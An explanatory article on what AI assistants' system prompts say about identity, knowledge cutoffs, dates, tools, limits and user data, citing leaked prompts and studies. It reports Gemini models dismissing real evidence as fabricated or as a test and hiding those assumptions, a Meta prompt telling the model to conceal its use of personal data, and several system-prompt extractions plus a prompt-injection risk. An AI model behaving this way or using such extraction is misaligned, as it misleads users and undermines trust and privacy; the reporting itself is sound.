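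The notice also shows how identity text goes out of date. The quoted passage names Opus 5 as the fallback model, but Opus 5 did not exist when Fable 5 came out. Samaa TV's *Claude Fable 5* reported at the launch that sensitive requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic must have changed the name later, either in the post or only in the quotation. Between July and November, Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and 5.2 to the notice but left in a remark that the situation is "very recent!"

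### GPT-5's instruction to insist

OpenAI used to name the model in the opening sentence of ChatGPT's system prompt. In April, Willison (2024) found the words "based on the GPT-4 architecture" in what appeared to be the prompt of an unreleased model that a testing site offered under an anonymous name. He suspected the model was a preview of something newer than GPT-4, and cautioned that system prompts "aren't guaranteed to contain truthful information". This caution applies to every identity statement, since companies write them to determine what the model will answer. *ChatGPT 4o System Prompt* (Zei33, 2026) reproduces the same form of words for GPT-4o.

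The GPT-5 prompt, which has the same date as the GPT-4o copy, gives the model's name in a rule further down instead of in the opening sentence. Under this rule, ChatGPT "should say GPT-5" when a user asks which model it is, and it is "still GPT-5" if the user tries to convince it otherwise. The rule probably exists because of the age of the training data. The prompt gives June 2024 as the knowledge cutoff, more than a year before GPT-5 came out, so a user who insisted that the model was GPT-4 would have been in line with most of its training text.

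The rule also states, partly in capitals, that the model has no hidden chain of thought, the working text that a reasoning model writes before its answer and that the user doesn't see. This may well have been true in that chat, because the prompt describes the model as "a chat model". But it was not true of everything OpenAI called GPT-5, since the prompt that Hughes extracted from the API lists separate channels for analysis and the final answer. A model with no private reasoning may invent some if a user asks for it, and the denial guards against that.

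The text is unconfirmed. TechBriefly's *GPT-5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025) reported that users of the forum Hacker News doubted a leak from the August 2025 launch and suggested it might be a decoy. But God of Prompt's *ChatGPT System Prompt* (2025), a page from a seller of prompt collections, has a copy dated 24 August, a month before Zei33's, that also includes the instruction to say GPT-5. The instruction is unlikely to be a one-off invention, since it appears in two copies with different dates. Neither copy is complete, and Zei33's replaces several tool descriptions with summaries.

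### Why models get their own names wrong

Training text mostly describes older models and rivals, and it can also pass on a rival's name directly. Many developers use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and some of those outputs may contain sentences such as "I was made by OpenAI". *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) distinguishes six kinds of identity confusion. A model can be wrong about its name, its creator, its abilities, its version or background, or its ties to other organizations, or it can mix up references to other services and models from its training text.

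A model can't work out the answer from its own writing either. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of a set of models had written a given text, and they did about as well as guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. When asked the simpler question of whether they had written a text themselves, their mean accuracy on 100-word texts was 82.1%, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

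*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports that without an identity line, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both said through the API that they were Claude 2.0. However, the question was "Which version of Claude are you?" or something similar, and a model that tends to agree with its user might accept the premise. In the rest of the experiment, which is better evidence, the researchers gave each model a list of pronouns, some meaning "me" and some "not me", and asked it to put one of two model names after each. When a line in the system prompt correctly said that the model was ChatGPT, GPT-4o matched its own name with "me" and Gemini's with "not me" in 98% of cases, averaged over 240 queries. When the line said that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 6%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, a false identity line lowered the figure from 77% to 4% when the other model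 was Claude. When the other model was GPT, the figure fell from 81% to 44%, which is close to chance and so doesn't show that Gemini took on the false name.

Krishna and Jain (2026) ran a much broader test in *STEMMA*, questioning 16 models about their name, developer and country of origin. They held 120 conversations with each model, or 90 if it could not process images, and usually gave it only a generic system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". They asked indirectly because they expected the models to do well on direct questions, and they followed up as many as three times if a model was evasive. Models claimed a false identity outright in 0 to 82% of conversations, depending on the model.

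| Model | False identity claimed outright | Including hedged or role-play claims |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 82% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74% | 92% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 66% | 81% |

GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B scored close to zero. The models that misidentified themselves mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This fits the results of Zheng and colleagues, who found that OpenAI was the most common false answer. Five models gave it, while four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic.

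These rates come from persistent and indirect questioning, so they overstate how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all the answers, and when Krishna and Jain checked some of its verdicts, they found it inconsistent in separating outright claims from hedged ones. The differences between models are too large to be explained by that inconsistency. Newer versions did much better. Outright false claims fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus, while MiniMax's next version improved by 20 points. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers trained the newer models more firmly on their identity, but could not confirm it.

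If they are right, companies will depend less on the prompt to teach a model its name and developer, but will still need it for facts that change after training, such as the list of the company's other models.

### Grok 4's missing surname

In July 2025, xAI discovered that Grok 4 searched the web when users asked for its surname, because it had none. According to xAI's statement, as recorded by Willison (2025), the searches picked up a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a run of antisemitic posts earlier that month. An assistant that can search the web can repeat anything people write about it online when describing itself.

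xAI added a rule for questions about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences. It told Grok that for these "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and that it should "represent the identity you already know, not an externally-defined one". Grok was to avoid searching in such cases, and xAI later added the words "even when asked". The unofficial copy of 13 July has the rule in its original wording, which is some evidence that the copy is genuine.

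xAI also explained Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions. When users asked Grok what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but it knew that xAI had built it, so it looked for the views of the company or Musk. xAI responded with another line, which requires "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

OpenAI's leaked GPT-5 prompt gives the model's name but tells ChatGPT to check an up-to-date web source for other questions about OpenAI. This makes sense because products and prices change and have official pages, while a model's name stays the same and many web pages joke about it.

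### One company's model in another's product

Waymo, a robotaxi company with the same parent company as Google, kept the name Gemini for an assistant in its cars. Jane Manchun Wong found the assistant's prompt, more than 1,200 lines long, in the code of Waymo's app before the assistant was released. The assistant runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1,200-line rulebook*. The prompt clearly separates Gemini from the Waymo Driver, the system that drives the car. A passenger who confused the two might tell the assistant to stop the car. Gemini can answer passengers' questions, change the music and adjust the air conditioning, but it can't steer the car or alter the route.

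An operator may need only one line in the system prompt to give a model another name. One line was enough for GPT-4o in experiments by Lehr and colleagues, who got similar results with "Kingo", a model that doesn't exist. Without such a line, the answer depends on the model's training. If a customer then asks an online shop's chatbot who made it, some models may name a company that had nothing to do with the shop or the model.

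## What the prompts say about the knowledge cutoff and the date

The system prompts of ChatGPT and Claude include the model's knowledge cutoff and today's date. The model can use these dates to calculate how old its knowledge is. It doesn't reliably learn either date in training, so the company has to supply both.

### Why training can't supply the dates

The training text doesn't show the date of a future chat, so the model can at best estimate it. It could reason that its newest text seems to be from June, that companies usually release a model a few months later, and that people then use it for a year or more. Such an estimate can be wrong by many months.

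Models often misjudge when their own training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models for their cutoffs and compared the answers with the dates that the developers state. Of the 23 models with a stated cutoff, 17 named an earlier date and the other six named the same date. Grok 4 answered late 2023, about a year too early. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, almost three years before the stated July 2024.

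One likely reason is that people keep writing about a month for years after it ends, so the training text contains relatively little about the last months it covers. Old text also gets into new data. According to *Dated Data* (2024), the date of a web crawl (a bulk copy of web pages that developers train on) doesn't match the age of the text in it. Developers also remove duplicate pages imperfectly, so outdated versions of the same text can remain.

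A model also does not store each fact with a date attached. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of the Tokyo Olympics. If a user asks what year the Games were scheduled for as of 2019, the right answer is 2020, but a model may answer 2021, the year they took place after being postponed.

### How the date gets into the prompt

Anthropic's placeholder is called {{currentDateTime}}, but in the copy of the Fable 5 prompt that a user posted in June, the software had replaced it with only a weekday and a date.

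OpenAI puts the dates at the top. *GPT-5 System Prompt*, Dejan's web page with a leaked ChatGPT prompt, has the lines "Knowledge cutoff: 2024-06" and "Current date: 2025-08-07" directly after the sentence that identifies the model. The copy has no rules for dealing with the 14 months between the two dates. Anthropic gives the current date once, in a sentence about the cutoff in the last paragraph of Claude's rules of behavior.

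Willison attributes the late position to caching. The results a model computes for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so stored results can be reused up to the first character that differs from the stored text. The model has to process everything from there on again.

Anthropic's developer prices for Fable 5.1 show how much this can save. A million tokens of new input cost $10, while a million tokens with stored results cost $0.25. Suppose the results for a 20,000-token prompt are stored, but the date has changed. If the date is 100 tokens from the start, the model has to process nearly the whole prompt again, which costs about 20 cents. If the date is 200 tokens from the end, the stored part costs about 0.5 cents and the new part 0.2 cents, for a total of about 0.7 cents.

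The saving may be smaller in practice. A date without a time of day changes only once a day, so most chats could share the stored results wherever the date was. By Fable 5.1's own account, Anthropic also adds the feature blocks after the core prompt. If so, thousands of tokens follow the date in a real chat, even though its placeholder is near the end of the published text. Anthropic may simply have wanted the date next to the rule that uses it.

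### From cutoff to release

Every model's knowledge is already out of date when the model is released. Claude Fable 5 has reliable knowledge up to the end of January 2026, and Anthropic released it on 9 June, 129 days later. The table gives the same gap for other models. Where a company states only a month, the count starts from its last day. The Claude cutoffs come from Anthropic's prompts and documentation, including *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German page that gives the prompt in English. The dates for the newer OpenAI and Google models come from *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026).

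| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (leaked prompt) | June 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 403 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 129 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 155 |
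| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 126 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 99 |

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (June 2025) observed that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. That trend has continued at OpenAI, where the gap fell from 403 days for GPT-5 to 126 for GPT-6 Astra.

A model's gap is smallest at release. By 9 November, when Anthropic revised the Opus 5 prompt, that model's gap had tripled to 162 days. A newer version doesn't necessarily have a later cutoff. Anthropic gives Fable 5.2, which came out in November, the same June cutoff as Fable 5.1. Cutoffs can also differ widely among the models a company offers at the same time. In early September, Anthropic's ranged from February 2025 for Haiku 4.5 to June 2026 for Fable 5.1, so a user who switched between those two models in one chat could see two correct cutoffs 16 months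 apart.

### A question about an officeholder

Claude's prompt includes rules for handling the gap between its knowledge cutoff and the current date, with current officeholders as the example. Suppose a user with web search off asks Opus 5 on 1 December 2026 who France's finance minister is. The prompt states the current date, which the software fills in, and gives the end of May as the reliable cutoff, so Claude can work out that its knowledge is six months old.

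Anthropic tells Claude to answer "the way a highly informed individual in May 2026 would" when talking to somebody from the current date. Such a person would know who held an office in May and that this might have changed since. Claude therefore names the most recent officeholder it knows of, adds that the information may be out of date and suggests turning on web search. It also has to say so if it isn't sure it remembers the name correctly.

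Suppose the user replies that the minister resigned in September and names a successor. The rules forbid Claude to confirm or deny claims about events after May that it can't check. Without this rule, Claude might insist on the old name because all its training text supports it, or it might accept and repeat a false name from the user. The drawback is that a user who is right gets no confirmation.

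Claude is supposed to mention its knowledge cutoff only when it is relevant. If a user asks for the capital of France, a warning about the May 2026 cutoff would just make the answer longer.

In September, Anthropic added rules to the same paragraph of the Fable 5.1 prompt that have little to do with time. When Claude states a web address, figure, name or fact that it can't verify, it must say so, and if it has no real basis for an answer, it must admit that it doesn't know. It also may not call users by a name they haven't given, such as one inferred from an email address. Anthropic seems to have extended its advice about old knowledge to anything Claude can't check.

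### Reliable knowledge and the last training data

"Cutoff" can mean two dates. The reliable cutoff, which Anthropic puts in the prompt, is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The training-data cutoff is the date of the latest material in the training data. For Fable 5, Anthropic gives January 2026 for both, and for Fable 5.1 both are June 2026. Haiku 4.5's reliable cutoff is February 2025, but *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, an Anthropic help page, gives July 2025 because it lists training-data cutoffs.

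According to the help page, Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on data up to August 2025, seven months after Donald Trump's inauguration. Anthropic still told the model in its prompt that Trump was president. Evidently, a model may answer questions about an event incorrectly even if its training data included some text about it.

Several research groups have measured cutoffs instead of relying on the companies' dates. Pęzik and colleagues gave each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. They chose events nobody could have predicted, such as an actor's death. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. An algorithm then looked for the dates at which the average score dropped.

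Grok 4's scores dropped in November 2024, the month xAI states as its cutoff. gpt-oss-120b's scores dropped in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023 and then to 0.05 after December 2024. After the second drop, it declined to answer 95% of the questions. That drop is close to Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025.

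In the table by Pęzik and colleagues, at least eleven models from nine companies have their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all stopped collecting data in the same week. The drops more likely have a shared cause, such as harder questions from that point on or a change in the web text available to everybody. This casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that Anthropic may have first trained Sonnet 4 on data up to early 2023 and then added less complete material.

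Li and colleagues tested newer models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The questions covered interest-rate decisions, market movements and similar facts, and the models had to answer from memory. For each model, they fitted an accuracy curve that starts high, declines and then stays low. They call the first month at the low level the boundary. To see how much the boundary depended on the choice of questions, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times on resampled questions. The last column shows the range of the middle 90% of the resulting dates.

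| Model | Official cutoff | Measured boundary | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 – April 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March – July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March – June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March – June 2026 |

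For the Claude and Gemini models, the stated cutoffs match the boundaries, though the two dates mean different things. A cutoff is supposed to be the last month that a model knows well, while the boundary is the first month in which its accuracy has reached the low level. Haiku 4.5 answered 37.0% of the questions about January 2025 correctly. For February, which Anthropic names as its cutoff, it answered 27.2% correctly, barely above the 25% that guessing would give. Knowledge can also fade over a long period. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its boundary.

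OpenAI's models appear to have some information from after their official cutoffs. Astra stayed above its low level for about a month after its cutoff and Sol for about three months, though Sol's range is wide and the true figure could be under two weeks. One possible reason, given in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, is that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while data the company collects later, such as users' ratings of answers, adds a little newer information.

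Finance questions like these are hard, and a model that can't recall a month's stock prices may still know who won an election that month. The drop is much clearer for better-known facts. Li and colleagues asked Sol for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 US-listed companies. Its answers were right, or close enough to count, for 87% of the results published before its accuracy began to decline and 31% of those published after its boundary.

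A company that writes a cutoff into the prompt therefore has to choose a single date, even though the model's knowledge tapers off gradually. If the date is too late, the model will present old facts as current. If it is too early, the model will add unnecessary warnings and refuse to confirm events it knows about.

### Later events written into the prompt

When a general warning isn't enough, a company can put the missing fact in the prompt. Anthropic did this with Trump's presidency until Opus 4.7 made the addition unnecessary.

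The Opus 5 notice about the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 solves a similar problem. Anthropic suspended access twelve days after Opus 5's cutoff, and Fable 5's release on 9 June was also too late for Opus 5 to know about. Under its general rule, Claude would neither confirm nor deny that Anthropic had taken the two models offline, but the notice makes an exception. It also states that the US Department of Commerce lifted the export controls on 30 June, and it includes a link to Anthropic's statement.

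Anthropic left the notice out of Fable 5.1's published prompt. That model's knowledge cutoff is the end of June, so its training data should cover the suspension and may cover the end of the controls. The two models returned on 1 July, a day after the cutoff.

Sometimes a prompt corrects outdated knowledge of events that happened long before the cutoff. In June, July and September, Anthropic told each new model to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of NEDA's, because NEDA's no longer works. NEDA, another American charity, closed its helpline in 2023, but many older web pages still recommend it, and a model that learned from them could send somebody in distress there.

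### The date in GPT-5's hidden API prompt

Developers who use a model through an API normally have to supply the date themselves, but in August 2025 OpenAI evidently added it to developers' GPT-5 requests without telling them. The text Tommy Hughes extracted begins with "Current date: 2025-08-15". Unlike the leaked ChatGPT prompt of the previous week, it gives no knowledge cutoff.

Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found two further signs that the text was real. Similar wording had already appeared in leaked ChatGPT prompts, including one for the earlier model o3. Hughes's text also used an unusual word, "oververbosity", for a setting. When Willison asked GPT-5 about that setting, it replied that the value was about 3 out of 10, although his question had mentioned neither the number nor the scale. This reply doesn't prove that the rest of the text is real.

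The line probably helps most developers, since their products can answer questions about deadlines without extra work. It is a nuisance for developers who want the model to act as if it were an earlier year. It also complicates forecasting research, where a model predicts events after its cutoff and researchers compare the predictions with what happened. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a model can't know about anything after its release date unless the company adds newer information through the system prompt. Researchers can't easily rule this out if the prompt is hidden.

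### Gemini 3's refusal to believe it was 2025

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). The model denied that it was 2025. In Karpathy's account, which *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces, he showed it news articles and images, and it accused him of making them with AI. It also pointed out supposed signs of forgery in real search results. Then he noticed that he had forgotten to turn on Google Search. After he turned it on, the model looked up the news and conceded that he was right.

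Karpathy thought he had received an early version with a "stale system prompt". If so, the model may have had an old date or none at all. Other users' experience suggests that giving it the right date wasn't enough.

In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), Alice Blair reports asking Gemini 3 to edit an issue of her AI newsletter. The system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the reasoning summary that Google shows users, Gemini called this an "implied future date" and decided to treat the newsletter as fiction. It also doubted that GPT-5 existed. It still returned the edits she had asked for, and its answer did not reveal these assumptions.

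The problem persisted for at least three months. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post, describes similar reasoning from a chat on 12 February 2026. The user asked about a recent event involving the US vice president. Gemini had the current date and real search results, but concluded that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing it. It treated the date in the prompt as further evidence of a test. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, but it spent a lot of time constructing hypothetical scenarios first.

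An earlier Gemini model did much the same. In *Time craziness from the past* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Gemini 2.5 insisted in March 2025 that it was May 2024. When the user sent a screenshot of a phone showing the correct date, the model called it hypothetical.

These are individual users' reports, and they don't show how often the problem occurred. Blair suspected that Google had trained Gemini 3 too heavily on tests, so that it treated everything as one. A participant in the discussion of the February post proposed teaching the model that its knowledge will at some point be months old and that the news will then seem surprising. Anthropic's sentence about an informed person from May talking to somebody from a later date gives Claude much the same explanation. A date line alone doesn't explain why the date is later than anything in the model's training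 data.

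## What the prompts say about tools, limits and surroundings

A model can use today's date to work out that its knowledge is old, but it can look up newer facts only if the prompt also describes a search tool. Companies therefore describe each tool in the prompt, often at great length. They also state what the assistant can't do and include facts about the app, the user and the current chat.

### How a prompt describes a tool

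A tool description usually gives the tool's name, its purpose, its arguments (the information the model supplies) and when to use it. *gpt 5.4 thinking*, an unconfirmed copy of ChatGPT's prompt dated 14 April 2026, has many such descriptions in its 1,444 lines. One tool, web, handles searches, share prices, sports results and weather. For weather, the model must supply a location and may add a start and a duration. OpenAI requires the model to use this tool whenever it needs a forecast, and to trust the result over anything on a web page.

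Suppose a user asks what the weather is like in San Francisco. The model first writes a request instead of an answer:

> {"weather":[{"location":"San Francisco, CA"}]}

The model writes this request in a channel called "analysis", which the app doesn't show to the user. ChatGPT's software recognizes the request, fetches the forecast and adds it to the context window with an ID such as turn0forecast0. The model then continues from this longer document and writes its reply. If the reply includes the ID in a special marker, the app displays a weather panel at that point.

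The model has to use the exact argument names because software reads the request. A program would probably reject a request that had "town" in place of "location", even though a person would understand it.

### Which tools the assistants have

In April 2026, Willison asked Claude Opus 4.7 to list its tools, and it named 23. The table compares them with the tools in the ChatGPT copy from the same month.

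| Ability | ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | web | web_search, web_fetch |
| Running code | python, python_user_visible, container | bash_tool |
| Files | file_search | view, create_file, str_replace, present_files |
| Images | image_gen (creates and edits pictures) | image_search (finds pictures) |
| Memory | bio (switched off in this chat) | no tool listed |
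| Past chats | no tool listed | conversation_search, recent_chats |
| Email and calendar | gmail, gcal (both read-only) | suggest_connectors |

OpenAI gives ChatGPT two tools for Python code. The model uses one to analyze files privately and the other to make charts or tables that the user will see.

A model keeps nothing between conversations, so Claude has two tools for looking up past chats. According to Mintlify's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a summary of a leaked prompt, one searches old chats by keyword. The other retrieves one to twenty chats by date, for requests such as "what did we talk about yesterday". Neither app's list includes a tool for controlling a web browser, though both companies offer one separately.

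OpenAI lists some abilities as settings. The ChatGPT prompts that Zei33 copied in September 2025 contain the lines "Image input capabilities: Enabled" and "Personality: v2" without explanation. The prompts treat memory similarly. In the GPT-4o copy, the bio tool lets the model keep information across conversations. In the April 2026 copy, the tool is still listed, but its description contains only a notice that it is disabled and an instruction to send users who want something remembered to the memory settings. If OpenAI had removed the tool from the list, the model might have told users it would remember things it couldn't save.

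Anthropic more often explains when Claude should use a tool. The leaked Claude 4 instructions from May 2025 told Claude to answer from its own knowledge if the facts were stable and to search at once if they changed quickly. Willison also quotes the rule for unclear cases, which was to answer directly and offer to search. A year later, Anthropic had largely reversed that rule. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, a side-by-side comparison of two leaked prompts, includes a section that requires Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world. The section also tells Claude not to end a reply by offering a search that the user's question already called for.

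The difference between the companies has narrowed, since the April 2026 ChatGPT prompt also has detailed conditions for searching. The model must search if there is more than a 10% chance that a fact has changed. If the question depends on who holds a job, it must search in two steps. To find the favorite restaurant of Apple's chief executive, for example, it first searches for "current CEO of Apple" and then searches again with the name it found. Otherwise it might search for an outdated name and find pages that seem to confirm it.

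### What the assistant can't do

Companies also have to state limits, because a model's training text is full of people agreeing to do things. If a chat model says "I'll get back to you this afternoon," as a human assistant might, nothing will happen that afternoon, because the model produces text only while it is answering. OpenAI therefore tells ChatGPT that it can't work in the background and must never ask users to wait or give them a time estimate for a later result. The exception is a scheduling tool, which starts a new run of the model at a set time.

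Other limits apply to a single tool. ChatGPT can search and read a user's Gmail but can't send, draft or delete messages, and OpenAI forbids it to imply otherwise. The Python tool has no internet access. xAI has given Grok lists of what it can and can't do. A screenshot that Willison reproduced in July 2025 shows a list of abilities, such as analyzing posts on X, followed by the start of a list of abilities that Grok does "NOT have".

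These statements can be wrong or contradict each other. One part of the ChatGPT copy limits Python code to 45 seconds, and another limits it to 300. Mintlify reports that Anthropic resolved one such conflict, when it introduced the tools for past chats, by telling Claude to ignore earlier instructions that it had no access to previous conversations. The old statement was presumably still elsewhere in the assembled prompt.

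Anthropic also warns Claude about missing files. A user may write "summarize the attached contract" and forget to attach it. In training text, a summary usually follows such a request, so a model could easily invent one. Anthropic tells Opus 5 that a message implying a file is present "doesn't mean one is", and that Claude should check for itself. The equivalent sentence for Opus 4.7 mentions only images.

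A model can also make the opposite mistake and deny an ability it has. This became more likely when Anthropic stopped putting every tool description into the prompt at the start, because the descriptions take up a lot of the context window. Claude can load the rest with a tool called tool_search, but until it does, it may see no calendar tool even though one is available. In April 2026, Anthropic added a rule to the Opus 4.7 prompt that "I don't have access to X" is correct only after a search has found no matching tool.

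Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an Indonesian page that gives the prompt in English, includes the November version of the rule, which states that the visible list of tools is partial. Its example is the question "did my team win last night". Claude should first look for a tool that can identify the user's team, and then for one that can fetch the score, instead of asking the user or giving up. The published Opus 5 prompt of the same date has no such section. Opus 5 may not need it, or Anthropic may have moved it to an unpublished block.

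### Questions about the assistant itself

Willison considers it "mostly a bad idea" to ask an assistant what it can do. A model has no direct access to the app around it, and its training text predates the newest features. If a user asks how to export a chat, the model may describe a menu from an older version or from a rival's app, and the answer will sound just as confident as a correct one.

Under the published Opus 5 prompt, Claude avoids such answers by sending users to the support site, since it "has no documentation access". Claude may still mention a few settings, including web search, deep research and memory.

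Claude Code handles the same problem by looking up the answer. In October 2025, Willison found an instruction in its prompt that applies when a user asks what Claude Code can do, how to use one of its features, or "are you able to" do something. The model must then fetch an index of the online documentation and read the relevant pages.

In Willison's example, he asked Claude Code why a hook, a command that runs automatically at certain moments, had not been triggered. Claude Code fetched the index, then a guide to hooks and the full reference page. It compared them with his settings file and found that the hook was looking for the prompt in a variable, when according to the documentation it should have read its input in a different format. A model relying on memory could hardly have found this mistake if the feature was newer than its training data.

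Willison wished at the time that ChatGPT and the Claude app would do the same. By mid-2026, both had such instructions. The April ChatGPT prompt requires at least one web search, restricted to OpenAI's own sites, when a user asks how to use an OpenAI product. In both of the Claude prompts that Diffchecker compares, Claude must tell the user that it needs to search, then read Anthropic's documentation and answer from it. Those prompts come from chats with web search on, while the Opus 5 text applies to some chats with it off, which probably explains why Claude is told in that text that it has no manual.

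### The app and its settings

Prompts contain little about the app itself. Anthropic tells Claude that people reach it through "this web-based, mobile, or desktop chat interface", without specifying which one the user has open. OpenAI tells ChatGPT that ads it can't see may appear below its replies. If a user asks whether there was an ad, the model must not deny it. It should explain that it can't view the app and that any labelled ad is separate from its message.

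ChatGPT can also use a tool to read and change the user's settings for the assistant's personality, the accent color, and light or dark mode. When a user complains about the tone of a reply, OpenAI wants the model to change the relevant setting and not just apologize.

Prompts often specify response length with a number. The April copy sets "oververbosity", the 10-point scale from the hidden GPT-5 API prompt, to 2, while the API prompt set it to 3. Anthropic uses a sentence instead. In the Opus 5 prompt, a separate tag after the behavior rules contains only the statement that "Claude's outputs are reasonably concise."

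Settings for effort are harder to interpret. The April copy contains the line "Juice: 96", and the API prompt had the same line with 64. The line isn't explained in either prompt, but it probably controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The leaked Claude 4 prompt had a clearer setting, a maximum thinking length of 16,000, presumably in tokens. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August report on a model update, paying ChatGPT users can now use a slider to adjust how much effort goes into a response. The slider may or may not work by changing a line in the prompt.

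A model can use a token budget to estimate how much text it can still process or write. One of the two Claude prompts in Diffchecker's comparison includes a tag with a budget of 190,000 tokens. A model given twenty long files can decide from such a figure whether to read them all or search them for the important passages. Budgets matter even more when a model works without supervision. The command that keeps OpenAI's Codex working towards a goal also stops it when it has used up its tokens, and one of the feature's two prompts deals with that limit.

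### Meta AI's block of user data

Some prompts also contain information about the person in the chat. The most detailed example comes from Meta AI on WhatsApp. A Reddit user asked the assistant for its instructions, and Tunguz, a blogger on the software business, reprinted the result. Nobody has confirmed the text. It has fields for saved facts about the user, interests, current location, home location, gender and age, which software fills in for each person. In this copy, the gender is "male" and the age is "unknown". Somebody blacked out the country, region, city and postal code of the home location before publication. The other fields are empty.

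Meta ranks these data and explains how to use each kind. Saved facts outrank interests, so if a user's interests include alcohol but their saved facts include not drinking, the model should rely on the saved facts. For local questions, it should use the user's current city, or their home city if the current one is missing. The model may use age and gender when suggesting education or entertainment, but it must not stereotype anybody.

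The model also must not tell users that it has their data or that it has used the data to shape an answer. Meta tells it to write "if you are interested in" instead of "given your interest in". A user who gets a suggestion for a hiking trail would think it was a lucky guess. If the user mentions something that conflicts with the stored data, the model should accept what the user says without pointing out the conflict.

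The one exception is that a user who directly asks what the assistant knows can be told up to five saved facts and three interests, plus age, gender, city, region and country. This is better than a complete ban, but it only helps people who already suspect the data exist. The answer may also be incomplete, because the limits apply however many facts Meta has stored, and the list omits the postal code.

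The concealment is a bigger privacy problem than the personalization. An assistant that knows the user's city can give a useful answer about the weather, as most people would expect. But users can't object to data they don't know about, or correct it when it's wrong. The block doesn't show where the interests come from, so a user couldn't tell whether Meta had taken them from earlier chats with the assistant or from somewhere else.

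Anything in the context window can also end up in a reply. The Reddit user saw only his own data, so nothing leaked to strangers, but he got it despite a rule against disclosing the instructions, which shows that such a rule is weak protection. The risk is greater if an assistant can read web pages or documents, because an instruction hidden in one of them might get the model to send the data to someone else.

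Another WhatsApp user, rizi85, extracted a Meta AI prompt with much less personal information and described it in *System prompt exfiltration of Meta AI agent in WhatsApp*. The prompt, dated 1 December 2025, included the sentence "The user is in Romania." He was concerned that Meta was sharing users' data with its Llama 4 model, and he reported the prompt to the company. Meta closed the report about a month later, saying that ways of getting around a model's safeguards don't qualify for a reward. It did not address his point about location. The concern seems weaker here than with the longer block, because a country is not very revealing and Llama is Meta's own model. Knowing the country may help the assistant choose the right laws or emergency numbers.

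OpenAI mostly keeps the user's location out of the main text. The April ChatGPT prompt describes a tool that returns the user's location and local time, and the model is supposed to call it for requests such as "laundromats near me". The location need not enter the context window in a chat about algebra. But the same prompt gives the user's time zone as "Reykjavik/Iceland", which identifies the country.

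### Agents that act on a computer

An agent's prompt has to describe an environment where the model's actions have consequences. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the model operates a browser and a computer for the user. Rutledge, a GitHub user, posted a copy of the agent mode prompt that was last updated in January 2026. It begins like the chat prompt, with the name, the dates and the line about image input. OpenAI then tells the model that the browser may already have the user's content loaded and that the user may be logged in to various services, before giving rules on financial activities.

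In the ordinary chat app, the model can't send emails through the Gmail tool because the tool has no function for sending. In a browser where the user is logged in to Gmail, the model can click "send". The same is true of a shop or bank site where the user is logged in. Because the list of tools doesn't limit what the model can do in the browser, the company has to spell out many of those limits or build other safeguards.

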